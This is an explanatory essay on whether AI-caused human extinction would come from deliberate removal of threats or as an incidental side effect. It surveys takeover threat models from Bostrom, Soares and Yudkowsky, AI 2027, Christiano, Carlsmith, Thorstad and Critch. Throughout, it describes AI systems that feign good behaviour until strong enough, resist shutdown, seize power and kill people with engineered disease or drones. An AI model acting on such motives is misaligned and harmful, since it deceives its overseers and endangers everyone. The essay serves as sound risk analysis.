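# Would AI-caused extinction be deliberate elimination of a threat or an incidental side effect?

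## What counts as deliberate killing and what counts as a side effect

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It doesn't describe how people would die, and researchers who agree on the danger disagree about the cause. Some expect an AI to kill humans because humans could stop it. Others expect the AI's industry to destroy what people need to live, or people to slowly lose the food the economy now provides.

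The terms need defining first, because the vocabulary makes the disagreement harder to see. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) cite the 2023 statement as an expression of what they call the "extinction doctrine", but they acknowledge that some futures under that heading leave humans alive, either in the ruins of civilisation or in permanent subjection.

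### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. A misaligned AI has goals that differ in important ways from what its makers intended. An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power, whether or not anyone dies. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a set of rough estimates from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, excludes from its definition any power that AI systems buy from humans in deals they mostly honour.

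Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their future. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three forms: AI systems exercise illegitimate control over what people do, people lose the capacity to build decent lives, or humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. People could suffer all three and still live for a long time. Extinction means that every human is dead. Redwood Research adds that the deaths must result from an AI takeover and occur within 300 years of it, and counts as dead anyone whose mind an AI rewrites, without consent, into that of a very different person.

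An AI takeover would not necessarily cause human extinction. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports that the entrepreneur once warned that humans could end up like monkeys, with only small pockets of the Earth left to them. Humans would still survive in that scenario. Even if extinction does follow a takeover, it may come years later. The researcher David Dalrymple, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, estimated that an irrecoverable loss of control was one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty.

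An AI could also kill most people without causing extinction. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one reader gave a 50% chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people and, if it does, a two-thirds chance that it kills everyone. Those estimates, both of which the commenter later lowered, imply a one-in-six chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people but leaves some survivors, who would number fewer than 80 million out of a population of eight billion.

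### Four causes of death

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, traced one line of reasoning through 12 speakers: a misaligned superintelligence "competes against, overrides, or displaces humanity", and extinction or some other catastrophe follows. Those verbs describe three quite different ways for humans to die, and there is a fourth that they leave out.

An AI might kill humans to remove a threat, because they could switch it off, fight it or build a rival. Soares argues that a species that has just built one superintelligence can build another. Redwood Research puts these killings in the same category as any deaths that make a takeover more likely to succeed or easier to maintain, and deaths in failed takeover attempts. The victims don't have to be dangerous themselves. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to Soares, pointed out that a weak AI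 might threaten people to make others back down, and then carry out the threat.

Death is a side effect when it results from something the AI does for another purpose, such as industrial growth. The possibilities in Redwood Research's notes range from boiling the oceans to dismantling the Earth. Soares adds that an AI could enclose the Sun to collect its energy, which would freeze everything on Earth. Christiano thinks it much more plausible that rapid industrialisation would ruin the climate well before anyone reached the Sun.

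In extinction by displacement, humans lose income, then influence, then the means of life to AI systems, without anyone deciding that they should die. Horses are the usual precedent. Carmakers had nothing against them, but, as Soares notes, their numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the automobile. The physicist Stephen Hawking described the economic part of this process in answers to the public, which Tegmark (2015) reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. Hawking wrote that "most people can end up miserably poor" if the owners of the machines lobby successfully against sharing the wealth. An argument for extinction by displacement must also explain how that poverty would lead to death.

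Those verbs leave out the possibility that an AI has a preference about humans themselves. Humans figure heavily in the training of AI systems, so training might give a system desires about them, not necessarily hostile ones. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the AI ends up keeping engineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves and that spend their days approving of everything. Redwood Research considers a preference about humans an unlikely cause of deaths, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. It guesses that if an AI took over, there would be an 8% chance of many deaths from this cause and a 4% chance of extinction.

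### Means and side effects

Moral philosophers have long discussed a version of the distinction between deliberate killing and side effects under the name of double effect. According to this doctrine, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good even where causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. An older version of the entry illustrates the forbidden kind of harm with a terror bomber, who aims to kill civilians in order to weaken the enemy. The standard contrast is a pilot who bombs a munitions factory knowing that people next door will die. If the district were empty that night, the terror bomber's mission would fail, but the other pilot's would still go as planned.

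The doctrine is about what is permissible, but for AI risk the distinction is more useful for predicting which changes in circumstances would save people. One test is whether an AI that could move every human out of its way at no disadvantage to itself would still have a reason to kill them.

An AI that kills people only because it wants to cover their land with data centres would have no reason to kill them if it could move them elsewhere without effort. An AI that kills people because they are a threat would still have a reason if they kept their knowledge and computers, because they could build a rival superintelligence from their new home. It would lose that reason if it could also disarm them without effort.

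If an AI kills humans to stop them from interfering, the killing is deliberate, even if all the AI wants is for the interference to stop. Otherwise, a terror bomber could claim not to intend civilian deaths because he needed the civilians only to seem dead until the war was over. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that such a narrow view of what an agent intends makes the doctrine "limitlessly permissive".

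A preference about humans usually passes the test too, because an AI that wants people altered or gone still wants that after they have moved. Displacement fits the test badly because there is no particular agent to ask, and each firm or AI system that stopped paying humans could truthfully answer no. Yet moving people wouldn't save them, because they would die from having no way to get food and shelter wherever they lived.

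The hardest case comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, who wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Suppose an AI takes human bodies apart for their material. This resembles killing people as a threat, in that moving them out of the way wouldn't remove the AI's reason, which is to use their bodies. But the plan doesn't require anyone to be dead. The AI would use limestone if it could get the same carbon from it more easily, and it would be equally satisfied if it could somehow extract the atoms and leave a living person behind.

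Philosophers speak of a problem of closeness when an act and a death are so closely connected that it seems absurd to intend one and merely foresee the other. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp open *Quinn on Double Effect* with a Talmudic saying to the effect that nobody can behead a chicken and disclaim responsibility for its death. To get round the problem, Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, extends the doctrine of double effect to any choice to affect someone directly where doing so brings harm, whether or not the agent intends the harm. Quinn objects to the presumption that the victim is available for one's purposes, which describes an AI harvesting human bodies rather well.

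Quinn's answer seems right about blame, but it matters less for whether people survive. An AI that kills humans as threats would be safer if they had never existed, while an AI that harvests their bodies gains a little from their existence and would stop as soon as some other material was easier to obtain. In the second case, the AI acts deliberately but the deaths are still a by-product, and a small change in how easily it can get materials could prevent them.

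### Anthills and gorillas

Two animal comparisons do much of the work in popular versions of the argument, and they illustrate different things.

The anthill example comes from Hawking's 2015 answers. A teacher whose classes picture evil machines asked how to represent Hawking's own view, and he replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, he explained, but if there is an anthill in the valley to be flooded, the ants drown. Musk used a road instead of a hydroelectric project in the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* (covered in Ducharme 2018, *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*). He says in the film that if humanity is in the way of an AI's goal, the AI will destroy it "as a matter of course without even thinking about it" (quoted in Fox Business, *Elon Musk*). Musk later told the journalist Kara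 Swisher that this was "a risk not a prediction" (transcript in Picciano, *Elon Musk Podcast*).

The ants' deaths are clearly a by-product, because an engineer who could move the anthill to higher ground at no cost would have no reason to drown it. The comparison shows that indifference can be enough to kill, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks a dangerous AI would have to be malicious.

The ant story doesn't account for extinction, though, because the reservoir drowns only the ants in one valley. For human extinction to happen this way, the AI's projects would have to reach every place where people live, or ruin something they all depend on. Ants also can't sabotage a dam or build a competing one, so the story doesn't cover killing to remove a threat. And Musk's "without even thinking about it" is a doubtful description of a superintelligence, which would know who lived in the valley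 and that they had built the AI.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, introduced the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). In the passage, which Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces, Russell notes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He then defines the problem as whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. This definition concerns disempowerment and doesn't mention death. Later writers sometimes use the problem to support broader claims. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes the passage to support the claim that humans would become obstacles to an AI's goal, but gorillas are hardly an obstacle to anything humans want.

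*Lost in the Mist* (Sullivan, 2016) reports that the number of eastern gorillas in the wild fell from close to 17,000 in 1995 to fewer than 5,000 by 2016, with demand for bushmeat among the causes. A hunter who sells gorilla meat wants the body and bears the animal no grudge, which raises the same difficulty as the hard case about atoms. *Great Apes and Humans* (Nature World News, 2015) describes mountain gorillas with guards around the clock, and reports that only the groups with this protection were growing and that living in a national park was not enough.

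Gorillas survive partly because some humans choose to protect them, at some expense, from other humans. The anthill story leaves out such protectors. Humans include both poachers and park rangers, and a world with many AI systems might be similarly divided, since the goodwill of one system would not bind the others. The gorilla comparison fails in another respect, because humans will control much of the process that produces AI, whereas gorillas had no influence over human evolution. Carlsmith (2022) makes this point about chimpanzees in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*

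### What each cause requires for survival

The cause of death matters because it determines what would have to be true for people to survive. Redwood Research argues that if an AI would kill people only as a by-product, keeping them alive would require so little of it that an extremely small motivation could suffice, though it might still boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter. Such a small motivation would do little to protect people if their deaths would help the AI win or if it wanted them dead. In those cases, human survival would have to be among the things the AI cares about most.

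Bales observes that sufficiently advanced AI systems would have little to fear from humans. Such systems would have little reason to kill people as threats, so that danger is greatest from an AI that could defeat humans but still has reason to fear them. However, an AI with nothing to fear from humans probably has no use for their labour either, which removes one reason to leave them unharmed.

Displacement is different because no single system makes the decision, so one merciful AI might not change much. People would need to keep something that can support them once nobody needs their work, such as property or enough political power to insist on a share.

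## One dominant superintelligence: killing for safety and killing for resources

Displacement can happen with nobody in charge, but in the older and better-known account of extinction, a single AI gets so far ahead of everyone else that it alone decides what happens to people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sets out this account at length and already includes both motives that later writers argue about, killing people for safety and killing them for resources.

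In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI with goals its makers would dislike behaves well while it is weak, because they could otherwise switch it off or retrain it. Once it is strong enough to win, it strikes. In a takeover scenario elsewhere in the book, the strike may eliminate the human species and any automated systems that could intelligently oppose the AI.

The other picture is infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns more and more of the matter it can reach into equipment for some goal. Even a limited goal can lead to this. Bostrom imagines an AI whose task is to make a million paperclips. After making them, it can never be completely certain it counted correctly, so it always has some use for more sensors and computers to check.

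Bostrom adds that an AI that was certain humans couldn't interfere might not target them. They would die instead because its reactors and solar panels had covered the ground they lived on. The same AI, with the same goals, might therefore kill people deliberately or incidentally, depending on how safe it already was from human interference.

### An AI that doesn't care either way

Yudkowsky and Soares make their fullest case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but Soares's 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?* is the shortest statement of the reasoning. There, he answers an imagined objector who keeps suggesting reasons the AI might leave people alone.

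Soares begins with the energy in living things, which animals get by eating plants and each other, and which an AI could get by burning them. Soares recalls, without having redone the sum for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day. This one-off gain seems very small for killing everyone, but Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to life would take it as well as richer sources elsewhere, because it would take any energy that yields more than collecting it uses. Even a small head start would let its probes reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

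People could also die without the AI attacking them. Enclosing the Sun would freeze the Earth, and industry on the ground could overheat it. Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, and a planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space, so an economy that keeps building power plants eventually warms the surface whatever fuel it uses. The fictional scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book ends this way, according to a *Book review* on a personal blog. The AI first makes humanity dependent on treatments for a disease that it engineered, and much later its fusion plants multiply until the Earth is too hot for people but not for factories. A longer summary by another reader, *Book Review*, describes a drawback of sparing people, which is that the AI would have to limit how much energy it generated.

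Yudkowsky and Soares also don't think people would be worth the resources needed to keep them alive. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they estimate that a human body uses at least 100 watts. For everyone alive, that comes to about 800 gigawatts, more than a fifth of the electricity the world generates. Soares argues in the post that cows survive partly because humans can't yet take a cow apart and make something more useful from the pieces. Similarly, he argues, an AI would trade with people only until it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

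Soares's other reason, the risk that people build a rival superintelligence, has nothing to do with resources. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill people than to make all its infrastructure robust against an unknown rival or to monitor people who were trying to evade surveillance. Yudkowsky also mentions nuclear weapons as a way humans might cause trouble, according to a summary of his appearance on the podcast Modern Wisdom.

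Soares calls the result "overdetermined" because each reason would be enough on its own to lead to extinction. An AI would still want the Sun's energy even if it could easily prevent rivals, and it would still have to deal with possible rivals if it had no interest in the Sun.

The argument about rivals is weaker, though, if the AI really is dominant. One commenter on the post noted that several superintelligent police for every living human would use little energy compared with what those humans need to stay alive. Christiano estimated that a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humanity. Soares suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. But an AI with that advantage would have much less reason to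 kill people as a threat.

That leaves the resource arguments, which depend on the AI being completely indifferent to humans. The post assumes this indifference without arguing for it. In reply to commenters, Soares acknowledged that the post's argument wasn't enough to show that everyone will probably die, and that it also had to be shown that AI is unlikely to care about people at all. He believes this, and thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

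In public, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly describe extinction as a side effect. Soares said in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that people would die like ants under a skyscraper. Yudkowsky told the podcast Hard Fork, as ForkLog reports, that something very powerful and indifferent generally destroys you, whether or not it intends to. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, gives the most likely outcome as the AI consuming the Earth for resources. The argument about rivals is a backup, and it should be, because it gets much weaker once the AI has won.

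### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives a dated timeline for this kind of story. In its "race" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps using an AI named Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against its makers. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. *AI 2027* explains that this means accumulating power and resources and eliminating potential threats, so the safety and resource motives are both present from the start.

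By December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it works through ordinary politics instead. AI 2027 explains in a note that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed. If it started colonising space a few years late, it would lose only a tiny fraction of the universe it could reach, whereas a failed attack on humans who still had nuclear weapons might stop it permanently. It reaches an understanding with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2029 a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Poverty ends, doctors can cure most diseases, and most people conclude that alignment is solved.

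Factories and robots fill the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean, until the only room left is where people live. For about three months Consensus-1 builds around people, with official permission, but then it finds them "too much of an impediment". In mid-2030 it kills most of them within hours using biological weapons. Drones then kill the few survivors, such as sailors on submarines and people who had prepared bunkers. Robots scan the victims' brains for later study or revival, and AI 2027 remarks in a note that "arguably" only a few people actually died.

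The killing is plainly deliberate, but the reason AI 2027 gives is that humans are in the way. By 2030 everyone in the story knows that humans would lose a fight, so if Consensus-1 could have moved them all out of the way without giving anything up, it would have had little reason left to kill the people in the cities. That doesn't explain why it sends drones to hunt down the survivors. A submarine crew isn't occupying land that could hold a factory, but it might cause trouble later, and some submarines carry nuclear missiles. AI 2027 doesn't give a reason for hunting the survivors, but the most natural explanation is that they are a small remaining threat. In that case, the demand for land accounts for the mass death, which becomes extinction only because the AI also wants to remove a threat.

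The ending also depends on the AI's indifference more than it first seems to. If waiting several years would lose the AI only a tiny fraction of the reachable universe, then building around people for longer, or getting materials elsewhere, should also lose it very little. AI 2027 partly concedes this in another note, which says the AI could preserve the Earth and harvest Mercury and the asteroids instead if the Earth were special to it. Consensus-1 waited in the 2020s because waiting made it safer. By 2030 waiting no longer benefits it, so it won't accept even a small loss.

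The race ending seemed most plausible to the authors, but they said they weren't particularly attached to the scenario. They compared guessing the strategy of such an AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Some readers thought the race ending was the only realistic path in the scenario, and others saw it as a science-fiction worst case. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario. It also reports that the authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence to 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries. The scenario suggests that spreading power wouldn't be enough by itself, since two rival AIs in it make a deal at humanity's expense.

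### When each motive is strongest

An AI has the most to gain from killing people while they can still shut it down. That is also when it is least able to kill them, and a failed attempt would reveal its intentions. Until machines can run mines, power stations and chip factories by themselves, killing everyone would also destroy the AI. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the research organisation METR thinks self-sufficient AI is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen.

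The dangerous period that Bales's argument implies, when an AI could defeat humans but still fears them, therefore starts only once the AI can also get by without them. If one AI pulls ahead very fast, the period might be too short for a war to be worth the trouble. If AI systems and humans stay closely matched for years, the period could be long and very dangerous. Agent-5 and its successor get through this period without attacking, because persuasion turns out to be safer.

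At first, an AI has little reason to kill people for resources. A small robot economy uses little land and benefits from having people around, and in *AI 2027* it initially grows faster because it can trade with them. Later it makes its own supplies, while its pollution, waste heat and need for space keep growing. Over the same period, human bodies become less attractive as a source of energy. Their 800 gigawatts might be useful to an AI that was short of power, but would be negligible to one that had enclosed the Sun. The lasting danger is damage to the human habitat, and an AI that wanted to avoid it would have to keep limiting its industry on Earth for as long as that industry could grow.

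AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares how an AI might treat humans with how humans treat orangutans. Most people would prefer orangutans to thrive, all else being equal, but humans destroy their forests anyway. This suggests that mild goodwill may not protect a species when its land is valuable. How much an AI would value the land depends on its circumstances. Redwood Research's list of cases in which humans might die includes an unusually impatient AI. It also includes several AIs in an industrial race that they can't coordinate to stop, if keeping people alive would take up a substantial share of any one AI's resources. However, an impatient AI would usually care less about taking over and be more willing to accept a deal.

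### Useful power and catastrophic power

Some sceptics think these scenarios assume a motive that the AI has no reason to have. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that such fears confuse intelligence with motivation. An AI could be good at working out how to reach a goal without having the goal of conquest. Humans have a taste for dominance, he argues, because natural selection is competitive, and engineers needn't copy it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same point in 2019, writing that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. In 2025, The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* reported that LeCun considered discussions of existential risk ridiculous.

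Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence doesn't come with any particular goal. *The Problem*, published by their institute, MIRI, argues that the danger comes from the means an AI would use to reach its goal. If the goal is to move a ball up a hill, people who get in the way are obstacles, just as a wall would be. Anyone who might switch the AI off is also an obstacle, even if the AI has no survival instinct, because the ball would then stay where it is. The post *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* goes further and argues that the plans themselves are dangerous. If you picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

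This is a good answer to the claim that an AI would need a lust for power, but it assumes that the AI pursues long-term goals. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the book barely argues for that assumption. MIRI does argue for it, on the grounds that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Pinker has another objection, which this answer doesn't address. He thinks that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so a system that would wreck the world to carry out one instruction wouldn't be intelligent enough to do so.

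Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a more careful version of that worry. Bostrom claims that certain means, such as power, would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad doesn't dispute that power is useful, but he argues that an agent may decline to pursue something useful, or may pursue it and stop well short of permanently disempowering humanity. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

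So the argument requires an AI's goals to be enormously wrong, not just slightly wrong. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad doubts that training will produce enormous errors, and he tried a small test. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

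That is weak evidence about what a system would do with real power. Soares gave a counterexample in the Clearer Thinking interview. When asked, chatbots answer correctly that they should advise a user with symptoms of psychosis to get some sleep, but in actual conversations they have responded differently.

There have been attempts to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. Thorstad examines a leading one, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), which models an agent moving between states that each carry a reward. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

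Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ, and R(*s*) is the reward for its current state. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Suppose one state offers every future that another does, once you relabel the states, plus some others. Turner and colleagues prove that if you shuffle the rewards among the states, the state with more options has more power at least as often as the other one does. A similar theorem covers which action is best. Shutdown leads only to more shutdown, so under most shufflings the agent gets more reward by avoiding it.

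Thorstad replies that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about any actual agent. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2 will shut itself down. Most ways of rearranging those numbers would make it carry on, but it acts on the values it has, and the others matter only if it could easily have ended up with them. Similarly, there are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but that doesn't make it a matter of luck that most people wouldn't rob her. He also shows that the result depends heavily on how the model represents shutdown. If you replace that single state with a large network of harmless ones, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave, the same theorem implies that most agents would tend to go there.

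The main disagreement is over how training selects an AI's values. MIRI expects training to produce unpredictable proxies for what developers want, much as natural selection gave humans a taste for sugar that no longer reliably leads to good nutrition. If so, counting the possible values helps predict which ones an AI will have. Thorstad expects a system broadly educated in human knowledge to have values much closer to what people intended. Neither view can be tested on a superintelligence yet, because none exists.

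Thorstad writes about disempowerment, but his point about degree affects the two motives for killing differently. An AI could kill people as a threat even if it wanted only a modest share of the world's resources. It would need only a goal that it expected them to obstruct and very little regard for their lives. An AI whose industry killed people as a side effect would have to keep expanding until the planet couldn't support them. Bostrom's paperclip maker would keep expanding, because it could always use another computer to check its count. An AI with several goals, some of them decent, might stop earlier because it valued another power station less than the people the station's heat would kill.

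## Many AI systems: war, loss of control and slow displacement

Bostrom's paperclip maker and Consensus-1 both end up with no rivals. If no AI gains such a lead, companies and governments might hand more and more of their work to many AI systems, and humans could lose control without any single system taking it. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways this could happen, which he presents as a more realistic alternative to the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators.

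### Going out with a whimper

The first part of Christiano's essay involves no attack. Machine learning works best on goals that are quick to measure, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score well. An AI could learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob decide whether he should, because no quick measurement would show whether it had succeeded.

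As AI takes over more decisions, measurable goals take priority. Companies use it to raise profits, and police forces use it to reduce reported crime. At first these measures roughly match what people want. Eventually, Christiano expects, profits would come mostly from manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and reported crime would fall partly because the system suppressed complaints. People would fix such problems as they noticed them, until the work became too complicated for humans and they had to automate it too. A country that slowed its adoption of AI would fall behind economically and militarily.

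In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people really would get richer for a while, so even well-informed people would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Human values would end up as one weak influence among many on a civilisation that spreads through the stars, but Christiano doesn't mention anyone dying.

### Going out with a bang

In the second part, the danger comes from AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. An AI that wanted influence for purposes of its own would also score well, because it would do its job well to get people to trust it with more. If developers then favour systems that seem honest, they also reward systems that only pretend to be. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He is somewhat reassured that training changes a system gradually,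 because the system might settle on roughly the right goal before it was clever enough for seeking influence to improve its score.

In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking AI systems behave well as long as humans could recover from a widespread automation failure. He expects control to break down during a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster, when a few automated systems fail and cause others to fail. Once humans can't restore order, each influence-seeking system does better by seizing what it can than by continuing to cooperate. The systems could all turn against humans at about the same time without coordinating. Humans could also lose control quietly, if generals gave an order one day and found that their automated forces ignored it.

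Christiano writes that the crisis would probably bring "lots of obvious destruction", but doesn't estimate how many people would die and never mentions extinction. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that such phrasing misleads readers into thinking that no robot armies seize the world, and cited a Vox article as an example. Christiano agreed that the phrase was an understatement.

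He defended the peaceful first part, though. He thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for example by training them to take actions that lead to videos people find acceptable. Those videos would still look fine when things had gone badly wrong in ways humans couldn't understand. But he also expected a robot takeover soon afterwards, perhaps about a year later, because technology would be advancing so fast. The bloodless loss of control might therefore only briefly precede a violent one.

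### Why Christiano thinks people would die

In April 2023, Christiano estimated a 22% probability of an AI takeover and an 11% probability that most humans die because of one within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. This implies that a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing most people. By "most" he meant more than half of humanity, so the implied chance of extinction is probably lower. He gave another 9% to most humans dying for other reasons in the same period, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. He warned readers to treat all these figures as having half a significant figure.

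In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says he thinks people would most likely be killed by war between powerful AI systems. Finishing industrialisation a few days sooner would gain AI systems as a group almost nothing in the long run, but it might let one of two rivals win the war and take a much larger share of everything. Each side might therefore ruin the climate or seize farmland, even if it would have left people alone in peacetime.

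The deaths in this case are mostly a by-product, but they are harder to prevent than those in Soares's account. A very small concern for humans might be enough to restrain an AI that had already won, but probably not one that might lose everything by slowing down.

Christiano next lists weak AI systems that kill people to win, either by carrying out threats or because they have no other way to be sure humans aren't dangerous. He also thinks AI systems might have preferences that conflict with human survival. They might dislike humans, be too impatient to delay colonising space, or want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Of these, only dislike would make human deaths a goal in themselves. He considers each of these causes more likely than an AI that doesn't care about humans at all and kills them for resources. He also said he hadn't thought about the question that much,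 so the ranking is tentative.

Soares didn't expect drawn-out fights over resources. Rivals that would both lose from a war have a reason to negotiate, and one commenter suggested that they might agree to divide the universe without including humans in the negotiations. Another commenter pointed out that colonial powers constantly fought each other and still conquered other peoples. Peace between AI systems would remove the urgency that makes war so dangerous for bystanders, but it wouldn't give humans a share of the resources.

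### Carlsmith's argument for disempowerment

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a more formal argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first released in April 2021. The argument doesn't depend on a single dominant AI. He notes that chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans even though no one human rules the world. The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he gives each one a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

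| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
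| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He didn't put much weight on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

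None of the six premises requires anyone to die. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith takes this to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. If humans survived but AI systems with bad goals permanently decided what happened, most of the good futures would be lost. He leaves 5% on the last premise for the possibility that the AI systems create a good future anyway. He thinks sharing power with AI systems might turn out to be right, but that humans should choose to do so rather than have it forced on them. He doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to rule over AI.

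Carlsmith's report treats killing as one of several ways an AI could gain or keep power. He says in a footnote that an AI might harm humans simply because they compete with it, without hating them or wanting their atoms. It could attack them with weapons, or damage their food, water or air. But it could also gain power mainly by selling useful services. Carlsmith also suggests that developers might train AI systems not to harm people directly but fail to stop them seeking power in other ways. Humans would then lose control to systems that were unwilling to attack them. It is therefore a misreading to quote his 5% or 10% estimate as a probability of extinction.

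### The production web

Christiano and Carlsmith describe AI systems that seek power. The computer scientist Andrew Critch wanted to show how humanity could die out without any one person or machine being the cause. His 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* compares this kind of process to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. The group gets there even if different people lead at different times.

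In Critch's main story, competition between companies drives the process. Managers find that AI can do most of their job, and companies that automate less fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other, until they form what Critch calls a production web, which needs nothing from companies outside it. The web replaces its human workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap that harm to consumers is hard to prove in court.

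By the time people are certain that the companies are working against human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies then stop serving people, and resources that humans need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, gradually run out. People have lost their jobs and influence by then, but they die from the damage to their environment.

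Christiano objected that well-aligned AI systems wouldn't do this. The machines in the story still build factories and supply them with electricity, so he asked why an AI that really served its company's shareholders wouldn't put the same effort into keeping them supplied with oxygen. Critch replied that the company's board would gradually stop checking on the AI, because the checks made the company too slow to compete. Each board would want the others to stop competing this way, but they would fail to agree on it. Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its board happy while leading it towards death is a central example of misalignment, so the story doesn't describe a separate problem.

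Shulman added that a few governments have enough power over companies to stop them. If their AI advisers were honest, those governments would learn that their own leaders were going to die along with everyone else. He thought this would motivate them more like the threat of nuclear war than like climate change.

I think — no single objection settles it, but Christiano and Shulman have the better of this exchange as far as extinction is concerned.

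For the story to end in extinction, either the AI systems would have to hide the danger or people who knew about it would have to keep going until the air ran out. Critch still became more pessimistic. In the 2021 exchange, he put the chance of this kind of race ending in extinction this century at 10% or more. By 2024, he put the chance of extinction through a gradual handover at 50%, in a passage that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes. He expected the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050, from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three.

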